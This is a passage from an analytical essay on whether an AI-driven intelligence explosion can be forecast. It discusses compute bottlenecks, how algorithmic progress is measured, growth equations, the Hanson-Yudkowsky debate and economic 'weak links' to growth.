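Both results come from the same companies and the same years. Compute became far cheaper relative to staff, and companies bought far more of it per employee. In the first specification, they bought more because it was cheaper. In the second, they bought more because frontier models had grown so much that each experiment cost more, even though each unit of compute cost less. Chips became cheaper at the same time as models grew, so these data do not show which explanation is right.

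The right specification depends on how well small experiments predict results at large scale. If they predict them well, a company with a fixed stock of chips can run many small experiments, and clever researchers can choose which to run. If they don't, researchers need large experiments, and better algorithms don't relieve the shortage of compute. A method that halves the compute needed for an experiment also halves the compute needed for a frontier run. Its developer will use the freed compute to train a more capable model, and the next experiment will have to match that model's scale. Chan and colleagues find the evidence mixed, because researchers already extrapolate some results from very small models, but tests with little compute may reveal less as frontier runs grow.

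Statistical arguments don't settle which specification is correct either. Whitfill and Wu note that if the first were correct, adding T should have left the estimate of σ unchanged. The estimate clearly changed, which favours the second. But the second is also more affected by the assumption about research compute. If research compute is always a third of training compute, every company in the data can run the same number of frontier experiments every year, and the regression has to estimate the effect of something that never varies. Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The second specification accounts for 98 per cent of the variation, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because training compute is built into both sides of the equation.

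Averaging the two estimates would be worse than choosing one. The average is about 1.2, which neither estimate supports, and because it is above 1, using it would mean assuming that compute is no obstacle. A forecaster is better off keeping both values as separate possibilities.

### Progress measured as what is left over

The same difficulty affects algorithmic progress. Researchers usually measure it as a residual, by estimating how much of the improvement in AI came from larger training runs and attributing the rest to better algorithms. This works only if the two contributions can be separated.

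Cunningham and colleagues use two formulas to show what can go wrong. Let C be capability, A the quality of algorithms and T training compute. In the first, C = A·T, so better algorithms always help. In the second, C = min(A, T)·T, where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two, so better algorithms help only until A reaches T. Suppose A and T both double every year until the supply of compute stops growing.

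| Year | A | T | C = A·T | C = min(A, T)·T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 64 | 64 |
| 5 (T frozen) | 16 | 8 | 128 | 64 |
| 6 (T frozen) | 32 | 8 | 256 | 64 |

The two formulas give identical results for four years. Once compute stops growing, as in a software-driven explosion, capability doubles every year under the first formula but stops growing under the second.

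The real history resembles the first four rows. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) reports that both compute and AI's "time horizon" grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. (The time horizon, a measure devised by the evaluation organisation METR, is the length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long a person would need.) The paper's model ties algorithmic progress to investment in compute which, as the paper points out, rules out a software-only explosion. Someone else could fit the first formula to the same two trends and get such an explosion.

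Experiments can do better than historical trends here, because an experimenter can vary the algorithm and the compute separately. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues did this at small scale in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They set out to explain an estimate from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) that better algorithms made language model training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

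Gundlach and colleagues first took a small transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, removed its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together they made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network researchers used for language before the transformer appeared in 2017. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so even for known improvements, combining individual measurements overstates the total. With generous allowances for better data and other changes they hadn't tested, they reached a total of about 76, which left a factor of roughly 290 unexplained.

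They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy performance target and 29 times less to reach a harder one, so its advantage grew with compute. Extrapolating this trend to 2023 training budgets gives the early transformer a 352-fold advantage. A change in how developers divide compute between larger models and more training data gives a further 3.7-fold gain, also mostly at large scale. All the improvements together give a gain of about 3,360-fold, and the transformer and the new division of compute account for 88 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale.

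On this evidence, much of the apparently steady stream of discoveries was a couple of discoveries that became more valuable as companies spent more on compute. Gundlach and colleagues also show that the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline model. In a hypothetical series of modern transformers with the same design, each trained with more compute than the last, efficiency rises by about 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at double that of a slightly older transformer. Since r is the growth of software quality divided by the growth of research effort, the choice of baseline could change r from a sizeable value to zero.

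A crude calculation shows how far the estimate of r could fall. Measured in doublings, a 76-fold gain is only about 43 per cent of a 22,000-fold gain. If r shrank in the same proportion, the estimate of 1.9 for language models would fall to about 0.8. This overcorrects, because the 76-fold figure applies to training runs far smaller than any that companies use today, but 0.8 isn't an absurd lower bound.

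These experiments provide only limited evidence. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and the results for 2023 are extrapolated to vastly larger training runs. The exact multiples are sensitive to how LSTMs scale, which few people have studied, and better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. However, the two changes still accounted for most of the gains when the difference in scaling was varied by 25 per cent. The study also stops at 2023, so it misses most of the work on models that reason at length before answering.

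Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had looked for a similar effect in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They allowed the rate at which performance improves with scale to change over time, and found that the effect was negligible. But they used data from past models, and later models tended to have larger training runs, so the data gave them little basis for separating the effects of time and scale. Even a small controlled experiment deserves more weight on this narrow question.

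Even if Gundlach and colleagues are right about the past, freezing compute would not necessarily stop progress. They estimate that switching from an LSTM to a transformer was worth a factor of about 77 at 2017 levels of compute, without a larger budget. Automated researchers who found another change of that size would get a large one-off gain from the chips they already had. Such a change might be hard to find, since an idea that helps only at large scale can look unremarkable in a small test. Past developers, whose budgets were growing every year, also had good reason to look for methods that worked well with more compute. Developers with fixed budgets would look for other methods, and the record contains little evidence of how much they would find.

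### What the wide ranges still exclude

A defender of forecasting can reply that even a wide interval rules some outcomes out. The lowest and highest values in Ho and Whitfill's three intervals are r = 0.38 and r = 3.212. In the previous section's model, with the first doubling again taking 4.5 months, progress at the lowest value slows from the start, but software still becomes almost 15 times better in the three years after full automation. At the highest value, progress reaches tenfold speed after about five months. So under this model, research is unlikely to stall as soon as AI takes it over, or to run ten times as fast within a fortnight. Knowing this would help a government decide how quickly it needs to be able to respond.

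Whitfill and Wu's results also provide evidence against σ being close to 1. Their two estimates contradict each other, but both are more than two standard errors away from 1, even using the larger of the two sets of standard errors they report. If either estimate is roughly right, compute is either a minor constraint or a severe one, and the compromise of dividing r by three describes neither case. This evidence is weak because it comes from only 27 observations from four companies.

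This reply correctly shows that poor data don't make every outcome equally credible. But it rules out outcomes using assumptions that the data can't check. A large jump in research effort on the first day of automation could raise speed tenfold at once, whatever the value of r. And if σ is near 0 and compute is fixed, millions of automated researchers would spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

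## When the equations themselves are uncertain

The standard model assumes that, after full automation, the growth rate of software quality varies as a fixed power of A. Measuring λ and β more precisely would not test this assumption. Premise 3 is that the equation might be wrong, and so might any equation that forecasters replace it with. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that although better AI may speed up the research that produces better AI, this feedback does not imply any particular law of growth.

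### Two equations that agree for two years

Suppose software is doubling every 4.5 months when AI takes over research, and its growth rate has risen by 59 per cent by the time it is ten times better. A forecaster using the standard model concludes that the growth rate is proportional to A^0.2, where A is the level of software and starts at 1. A second forecaster thinks each doubling of A adds a fixed amount to the growth rate, rather than a fixed percentage, and fits the same history with a growth rate proportional to 1 + 0.254·ln(A). The two growth rates never differ by more than 3 per cent over the tenfold improvement. The forecasts below use these two formulas.

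| Months after full automation | Improvement with A^0.2 | Improvement with 1 + 0.254·ln(A) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10-fold | 11-fold |
| 24 | 830-fold | 460-fold |
| 30 | 400,000-fold | 6,600-fold |
| 32.5 | infinite | 24,000-fold |

More data would narrow the error bars on 0.2 and 0.254, but each set of error bars is valid only if its formula is right. We could tell these two formulas apart with a very accurate record, but other formulas would fit that record equally well and diverge later.

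The table also supports using simple models for short-term forecasts. After two years the forecasts differ by less than one doubling, so a government planning two years ahead could use either equation. The choice of equation matters most for forecasts far beyond anything observed, which include most forecasts of an explosion.

### When growth reaches infinity

Ord starts from a more general equation,

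dA/dt = f(A)

where f can be any rule that links the level of AI to its rate of improvement. A small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times all the way from the starting level A₀ gives the date at which A becomes infinite:

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If the total is infinite, A never gets there. (f must also stay above zero, or A would get stuck on the way.)

For a power law, f(A) = A^(1+ε), with A₀ = 1, the integral equals 1/ε, so A reaches infinity after 5 units of time if ε is 0.2 and after 100 if ε is 0.01. This time is finite for any positive ε, so under the standard model any growth that stays faster than exponential must reach infinity in finite time. Ord shows that this conclusion follows from the choice of a power law and isn't true in general.

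His counterexample is f(A) = A·log(A), under which A outgrows every exponential but doesn't reach infinity on any date. The integral of 1/(A·ln A) is ln(ln A), which rises without limit, though extremely slowly. Every squaring of A therefore takes the same time, so going from 10 to 100 takes as long as going from 100 to 10,000, or from 10,000 to 100 million. A never reaches infinity because that would take an endless number of squarings. Under a power law with ε above 0, however, each doubling is quicker than the last, and their times add up to a finite total.

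Growth of this kind could occur if A were the number of automated researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of A, because they learned a little from one another. Ord considers this plausible but fragile, since growth could easily fall below that rate if researchers duplicated some work or if new ideas gradually became harder to find.

The integral runs over every level of A up to infinity, so measurements over a limited stretch can't settle whether A reaches infinity in finite time. Later acceleration could make up for progress that looks weak now, and a later slowdown could offset progress that looks strong. Ord gives the example of a capability measure that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. If the monthly rate keeps rising by ten points, A grows as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. That is about 1,300-fold in a year,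 and A remains finite at every date, though someone who had learned the subject from the standard model would expect it to reach infinity on a definite date.

### Fixed and shrinking generation times

The equation dA/dt = f(A) also assumes that every gain immediately helps to produce the next. Real improvements come in rounds. If A_n is the level of AI after n rounds, then

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

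and no choice of f makes A infinite after a finite number of rounds, because each round adds a finite amount. With f(A) = A², for instance, the continuous equation reaches infinity on a definite date, whereas the version in rounds is merely extremely fast.

Infinite growth by a definite date requires infinitely many rounds of improvement before that date. Ord proves that it happens if and only if the rounds' durations add up to a finite total and their gains add up to an infinite one. The gains needn't get bigger from round to round. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist, described such a case in 1985. Suppose AIs doing research take two years to double the speed of computers. Infinitely many doublings then fit into four years, because the AIs run twice as fast after each one and need only one year for the second doubling, half a year for the third, and so on.

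The following example compares three developers, all of whom start with A = 1 and need three months for the first generation.

| Generation time | Gain per generation | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 months | A is multiplied by 2, then 4, then 8, and so on | 2 | 8 | 1,024 | 69 billion |
| Halves every time | A rises by 1 | 2 | infinite | – | – |
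| Halves until it reaches one day | A rises by 1 | 2 | 9 | about 190 | about 560 |

Whether a growth law leads to infinity is a poor guide to how dangerous the next two years would be. For the developer whose generation time halves without limit, A reaches infinity after six months, but four hours before then it is only 11, and 15 seconds before, it is 21. If the generation time cannot fall below one day, A ends up growing by 1 a day. For the developer with a fixed generation time, A never reaches infinity, but the AI has improved 69 billion-fold after two years.

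Growth may not reach infinity in a finite time even if generation time shrinks towards zero, because it may shrink too slowly. If the nth generation takes 3/n months, the first four take 3, 1.5, 1 and 0.75 months, and the total time grows without limit as generations are added. A forecaster also cannot infer the generation time from how fast AI is doubling. In the first row of the table, every generation takes three months, but the doubling time falls from three months to one and a half, then to one, and eventually towards zero.

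Ord expects each round of improvement to take some minimum time, which would rule out infinite growth. Some loops run in seconds, but they cover only a small part of what makes AI better at research, and they would probably run out of improvements unless the rest advanced too. On this view, growth would normally be faster than exponential for a period without ever heading towards infinity.

Generation time also affects ordinary forecasts, which don't predict literal infinity. By the end of the 17-month calculation based on Chan and colleagues' figures, software is doubling about every two weeks. If every improvement had to go through a three-month training run, each run would have to deliver about six doublings, a 64-fold gain. Unless developers found much faster ways to improve their models, progress would fall behind the equation well before it reached ten times today's pace.

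### What A measures

Even the right equation is of little use if its variable A represents the wrong quantity. In the standard model, A usually stands for efficiency. Ord points out that the model then describes an explosion in the amount of labour, not in intelligence. He regards this as something of a lower bound, because a developer could also make the researchers smarter.

When intelligence is measured directly, whether AI progress is accelerating can depend on the units. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating for players. But Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, so the programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have improved exponentially. Whether growth reaches infinity depends less on the units, since if A goes to infinity then so does log(A), but it still depends on what is measured. When a system stops making mistakes, the average time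 between them becomes infinite, but its accuracy is only 100 per cent. Ord says METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like this, and an infinite horizon would show only perfect reliability on the kinds of tasks in the test.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* objects to putting all of research ability into a single number. If only the total matters, some number of first-year computer science students must be able to do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The paper finds this implausible and separates two effects of better AI technology. Efficiency, the output per unit of compute on tasks that AI can already do, rises as A^η. The share of research tasks that only humans can do falls as A^(−μ), which is the paper's measure of capability. A software-driven explosion then requires both

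λη > β (efficiency) and λμ > (1−σ)β (capability)

where σ again refers to substitution between research tasks.

If efficiency improves fast enough but capability does not, the tasks left to people eventually limit overall progress. In the opposite case, the developer has to spread a fixed supply of automated labour over more and more tasks. For example, a laboratory with 1,000 human researchers and enough compute for the equivalent of 9,000 automated ones can never produce more research than 10,000 researchers could, even if AI learns to do every task. As ideas get harder to find, that workforce will make slower and slower progress.

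To estimate capability, the paper combines METR's time horizon with the spread of task lengths in METR's tests. It assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and no longer ones, and that tasks become rarer at a steady rate as their length increases. Its central estimate is that each doubling of the horizon automates 60 per cent of the work that only humans could do before. After attributing just under half of the horizon's growth to software, the paper estimates the return from capability at 3.45, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.60 to 8.22. Its central estimate of the return from efficiency is 1.07, and this return is lower than the return from capability in 80 per cent of the simulations.

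Changing the equation has only a modest effect on the main result. Efficiency passes its threshold in 56 per cent of the simulations, but an explosion also requires capability to pass its own threshold, and both do so in 49 per cent. According to the paper, 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion. The figure depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, and every simulation uses the same equations.

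Some assumptions in those equations could matter more than the inputs. In the model, the share of tasks that only humans can do keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. If AI could do all the tasks at some finite level of capability, the capability condition would disappear, and efficiency alone would decide the outcome. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, and a shortage of it could prevent an explosion even if both returns were high. And because the model counts better work on a given task as efficiency, one outstanding solution is worth the same as some number of adequate ones. The problem of the students and Radford therefore recurs within single tasks, though according to the paper it is easier to accept there than for research as a whole.

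### Spurts that end by themselves

An acceleration can stop even though AI is as good at research as ever, because AI improves only some parts of a system. Cunningham and colleagues model this with two necessary processes, where the total compute required is the sum of what each process uses. AI helps to improve only one of them.

Suppose that training a model takes 100 units of compute, 90 of them for a process that AI can improve and 10 for one that it can't. AI makes the first process twice as efficient in one year, four times as efficient in the next, then eight times and then sixteen.

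| Year | Cost of the improving process | Cost of the other process | Total | Overall gain in that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90 | 10 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 45 | 10 | 55 | 1.8-fold |
| 2 | 11.3 | 10 | 21.3 | 2.6-fold |
| 3 | 1.4 | 10 | 11.4 | 1.9-fold |
| 4 | 0.1 | 10 | 10.1 | 1.1-fold |

After two years, a forecaster who saw only the last column would report accelerating progress and might predict an explosion. After four years, progress has almost stopped, and overall efficiency cannot rise more than tenfold unless someone improves the other process.

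The room left for improvement limits how much AI can speed up each part of AI research. For example, if the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip already achieves half of the maximum efficiency, AI can at most double that efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new architectures, where testing an idea takes a lot of resources. Early acceleration could therefore come disproportionately from the parts of the work where progress is easiest for AI.

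They also offer a partial answer to premise 3. They think nobody understands how human researchers, AI and experiments combine to produce new algorithms, because this depends on the returns to intelligence and on how humans and AI differ. But knowing whether progress is accelerating now requires only the elasticities at the current level of AI, which may be measurable without knowing the full equation. Those measurements would be valuable, although the forecaster in the table would also have measured the first two years correctly.

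### How many researchers can work at once

The standard model puts no limit on the gains from adding researchers. At λ = 0.5, a trillion times as many researchers would make progress a million times as fast. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), the economist Phil Trammell argues that this cannot be right. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, usually several times over.

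A simple version of this limit is Amdahl's law, which *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) cites as a hard upper bound on the gains from working in parallel. If a tenth of a job must be done in sequence, unlimited helpers can make it at most ten times as fast. AI research has sequential steps too, since some calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones. Researchers also have to divide up the work, avoid repeating one another and combine their results.

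Trammell therefore adds "parallelization technology" to the model, meaning the tools and methods that allow more researchers to work usefully at the same time. Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents is an example. Effective research effort is then limited by whichever is scarcer, researchers or the means of using them in parallel. After full automation, there are three possibilities:

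- Parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the supply of research effort. The standard result still holds.
- It improves more slowly than that, but faster than the technological frontier. An explosion still occurs, but takes longer.
- It improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation may raise the growth rate, but progress does not keep accelerating.

Trammell thinks a lack of researchers has usually been the tighter limit. If so, past growth rates contain little information about the other limit, and an r well above 1 would not be enough to predict an explosion, though an r below 1 would still be evidence against an explosion that relied on a fixed stock of inputs.

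Trammell nevertheless expects automated research to produce a technological explosion. Copies of a model start with the same knowledge and can share code and results immediately, so the number of researchers that can work together may jump when AI replaces people. Each copy could also become a better researcher, which would speed up progress even if no more of them could work in parallel. For now, the copies' similarity is a drawback. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, but he expects developers eventually to make AI teams more varied than human ones.

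### Feedback through other technologies

The standard model can also underestimate the acceleration because it leaves out feedback loops, such as the one through better chips. In another such loop, better AI could increase economic output, some of which would pay for more research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model a network of technologies and find that growth becomes explosive if these loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

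Two feedback loops that would each fizzle out alone can together make growth accelerate. Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in software speeds up software research by 0.8 per cent and chip research by 0.3 per cent, while a 1 per cent improvement in chips speeds up chip research by 0.8 per cent and software research by 0.3 per cent. If only software improves, software research speeds up by less than software does, and growth slows. If both improve by 1 per cent, research in each field speeds up by 1.1 per cent, and growth accelerates. A forecaster who measured only the effect of software on software research would wrongly predict a slowdown.

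In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. Ord argues that infinite growth requires rounds of improvement to become arbitrarily short, which is hard to believe of a loop that depends on chip factories. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the larger economic loops to be slower. These loops may therefore add little in the first year of an explosion but still determine whether growth continues after software alone would have slowed.

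### Whether earlier growth is a guide

Because so many equations are possible, forecasters could stop modelling the mechanism and instead look at what happened when earlier inventions improved people's ability to invent. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this approach in late 2008, in blog posts collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

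Hanson asks the reader to imagine an investor considering a company called UberTool, which plans to develop a set of tools that improve one another until the company can dominate most industries. He observes that tools have always helped make better tools, and that sometimes a group of them improves very quickly. Such bursts usually end soon, and at most three in human history substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. The closest real case he knows is Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving its tools, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concludes that useful tools require thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large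 community of builders and users.

Change could still be fast under this view. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) cites Hanson's prediction that the world economy's doubling time would fall to between a month and a year. In a scenario that Yudkowsky builds around this figure and loosely attributes to Hanson, growth speeds up gradually as AI does more of the economy's mental work, and no single AI system contributes more than a tiny part of the progress.

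Yudkowsky replies that the process behind the historical record would itself change. People could not use the gains from farming, science and computers to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite the way they think. An AI could make the equivalent changes to itself. He illustrates the danger of extrapolation with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the other neutrons alone had been enough to reach 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi could keep the reaction under control because he understood the physics. Someone who kept adding uranium and assumed that neutron levels would follow the same trend could have caused a disaster.

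The example also shows that generation time matters, since the same multiplication factor gives doubling times that differ by a factor of 1,200. A related argument in economics is the Lucas critique, that statistical relationships from the past can break down when a new policy changes how people behave. Yudkowsky contrasts it with the "outside view", which means forecasting from the record of similar cases.

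Hanson's side has a good answer to the reactor example. Fermi had a well-tested theory, and Yudkowsky admits that nobody understands the possible designs for minds nearly as well. Without such a theory, we can know that the process will change but not whether growth will speed up or slow down. Yudkowsky describes a "fizzle", in which each further gain in intelligence requires exponentially more computing power and millions of artificial geniuses achieve little more than one. His argument against a fizzle also relies on history, in this case the history of evolution. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He calls this version of the argument incredibly oversimplified.

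Yudkowsky's best reply on Engelbart is that better tools feed back into engineering only indirectly. A better word processor saves an engineer some time, but it doesn't produce a better engineer or a thousand copies of one. Full automation would also weaken Hanson's point about small insights. A company that could run the equivalent of millions of researchers could have the large community of tool builders inside its own data centres, though perhaps not the variety of outside users. Hanson was not persuaded in 2008, and wrote that he didn't see why AIs would have more of a cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

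The later history of AI partly supports both sides. Companies with thousands of staff built the current systems over many years, much as Hanson would have expected. But from their experiments, Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gain in training efficiency up to 2023 to two changes, which is hard to reconcile with progress coming from thousands of equally important small insights.

There have been at most three transitions, which is too few to estimate how fast a fourth would be, but the many bursts that never became transitions are a good reason to doubt any particular claim that a new one has begun. Yudkowsky's argument is a stronger objection to calculations that take λ and β from decades of human research and apply them to a workforce of machines. A forecaster who accepts it should allow for returns well below or well above the historical estimates.

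## From AI capabilities to effects on the world

The fourth premise of the argument for unpredictability is that AI's effects on the world would still be very uncertain even if a forecaster knew how good AI would be in every year until 2050. The closest thing to a test of this premise is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a survey that asked people to assume a given level of AI and then forecast the American economy.

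In the "rapid" scenario that Karger and colleagues put to economists, AI in 2030 surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, at no greater cost, and can shorten years of research to months or days. The median economist expected GDP to grow by 3.5 per cent a year around 2050 in that scenario, one percentage point more than without assuming it. But the economists' 80 per cent interval ran from 1 to 7 per cent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey. An economy doubles in 70 years at 1 per cent growth and in ten at 7 per cent. Karger and colleagues also found that experts' disagreement about the long run came mainly from different views of how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less from different views of how fast AI would improve.

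This supports the premise, though imperfectly. The scenario specifies AI capabilities only for 2030, so forecasts for 2050 still depend on 20 years of unknown AI progress. The survey also measures economists' opinions, and no economist has seen an economy with such AI.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

A rising capability curve may reflect skills that matter little outside the laboratory. Cunningham and colleagues give a condition for when accelerating progress in narrow capabilities, the ones that improve algorithms, will also speed up progress in broad, economically useful ones. It depends on the pass-through, the percentage by which broad capabilities rise when algorithms become 1 per cent more efficient. If the pass-through falls quickly enough as algorithms improve, broad progress slows while algorithmic progress speeds up.

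For example, suppose the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency A is proportional to A^0.2 and the pass-through is proportional to A^(−0.3). The loop is then accelerating, but broad capabilities grow at a rate proportional to A^(−0.1). When algorithms are 1,000 times as efficient as at the start, their efficiency is growing about four times as fast as it was then, while broad capabilities are growing about half as fast.

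Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a shortage of data could cause such a fall. In mathematics and programming, a model can generate its own attempts and learn from automatic checks. Chan and colleagues point out that feedback in biology may be slower, noisier or more expensive. A company might therefore have an AI that cuts its training costs every month but cannot predict which of ten promising molecules will damage a patient's liver.

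Cunningham and colleagues call their clean split a strong simplification. They think a narrow acceleration would plausibly cover much of mathematics and coding, and could eventually spread to work that is harder to check. A narrow acceleration could still do harm, because hacking requires programming skill.

### Weak links in the economy

Broad capabilities would still have to work alongside everything that AI hadn't improved. The economist Charles Jones, who introduced the equation behind the standard model, makes this the central point of *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026). People have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but their productivity hasn't risen in proportion. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, for example, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert. American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent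 a year for 150 years, through electrification, antibiotics and the internet, without a lasting acceleration.

Jones calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, write total output as

Y = [sum over all tasks of Y_i^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where Y_i is the output of task i. Here σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another, across the whole economy. When σ is below 1, unlimited output of some tasks still leaves total output finite. If those tasks initially make up a share s of the economy, and nothing else changes, total output is multiplied by (1−s)^(−σ/(1−σ)). The following figures come from that formula.

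| Share of the economy with unlimited output | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.08 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 16 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 2.7 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 99% | 3.2 | 7.2 | 100 | 100 million |

Software is about 2 per cent of the American economy, so unlimited free software would make the country 2 per cent richer at a σ of 0.5. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's article, reports that GDP would rise by 19 per cent if AI replaced all cognitive labour. Jones takes cognitive labour to be half of the economy's inputs, and the 19 per cent rise matches the table's figure for a σ of 0.2.

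The table is too pessimistic in one way, because it assumes that people who lose their jobs to AI do no other work. If all the workers and equipment moved to the remaining tasks and were just as productive there, the exponent would become −1/(1−σ). Automating half the economy at a σ of 0.3 would then raise output 2.7-fold, rather than by 35 per cent. The actual increase would probably be between these two figures, because some workers could retrain, as an accountant might for nursing, but they can't replace inputs such as farmland.

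Jones and Tonetti also simulate how automation might spread. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have, so an economy gains by handing more tasks to machines. In their simulations, if the gap stays at 3.6 points, its historical value for American private business, incomes in 2060 are only 13 per cent above the previous trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, where the gap has been 9.5 points, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks.

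Jones and Tonetti run the slower simulation twice, once with 3 per cent of tasks permanently reserved for people and once with every task eventually automated. Growth ends up very slow in the first economy and explodes in the second, yet the two are indistinguishable for 75 years. As with λ and β under steady growth, a longer record would not help forecasters much. The inputs are also uncertain, because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over since 1950, a step they call heroic.

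### The case for explosive growth

Both simulations extend historical rates of improvement in machines rather than starting from an intelligence explosion, which might greatly exceed those rates. Partly for this reason, Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones and Tonetti, predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040. Bayesian Investor also expects automation to happen earlier than Jones does.

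Weak links do not rule out such growth. At a σ of 0.3, with unlimited output from every automated task, the economy grows by 30 per cent a year if the share of tasks that still depends on people falls tenfold about every four years. If all the displaced workers and equipment move to the remaining tasks, a tenfold fall about every 12 years is enough. (Both figures are arithmetic from the same formula.) *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* leads to a similar conclusion, that growth can explode despite bottlenecks provided automation advances fast enough. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts it with Jones's work on this point.

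In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) call the physical side of the argument an industrial explosion. Machines have always needed people to work with them, so adding machines has brought smaller and smaller gains. If robots could do nearly all skilled manual work, they could build mines, power plants and factories that produced more robots, and the industrial base could double repeatedly without more human workers. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a fairly gradual start, because people would have to help build the first robots.

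According to Karger and colleagues, Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) gives roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly substitute for human labour. The condition matters more than the odds, because an economist who expects people to keep doing a few essential tasks, for technical or legal reasons, can accept the rest of the argument and still forecast modest growth.

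GDP could also miss the most important effects. Conversable Economist suggests that several more decades of healthy life might be worth more to people than faster growth.

### Experiments, institutions and other slow steps

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will more likely than not produce a century's worth of technological progress within a decade. In their simple model, this requires research effort to grow about 1,000-fold, which they raise to 10,000-fold to allow for experiments and equipment. Raising the number may be the wrong kind of adjustment, because if thinking is a poor substitute for experiments, extra thinking eventually stops helping. The same may happen in AI research when compute is short.

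Abundant AI thinking could make each experiment more useful. Suppose the trials for a new medicine take six years and one candidate in ten passes. If AI designed candidates so well that half of them passed, the same number of trials could produce five times as many successful medicines. Each would still take at least six years to reach patients, unless simulations or new rules shortened the trials. A forecaster could therefore be fairly confident about the earliest date these medicines could arrive but have little idea how many there would be.

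They also reply that the slowest field doesn't set the overall pace. Even if medicine made no progress, mathematics and computer science might still advance enough to make up a century's progress. This argument is reasonable for counting discoveries but much weaker for incomes, because a σ below 1 means that great abundance in some areas can't make up for scarcity in others.

Political decisions are also slow. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. They compare this to technology changing at its normal speed over a century while everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Someone who forecast the technology correctly would still not know what people with so little time would decide.

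### Which technology arrives first

AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. Chan and colleagues point out that a virus then copies itself and spreads, whereas people have to make, distribute and administer a vaccine. If infections doubled every five days, a 100-day delay would allow 20 doublings, turning one case into about a million. Cutting 30 days from the vaccine's design would prevent six of those doublings and leave 1/64 as many cases. But if AI had already reduced the design time to almost nothing, better AI could save more time only by speeding up manufacturing and distribution.

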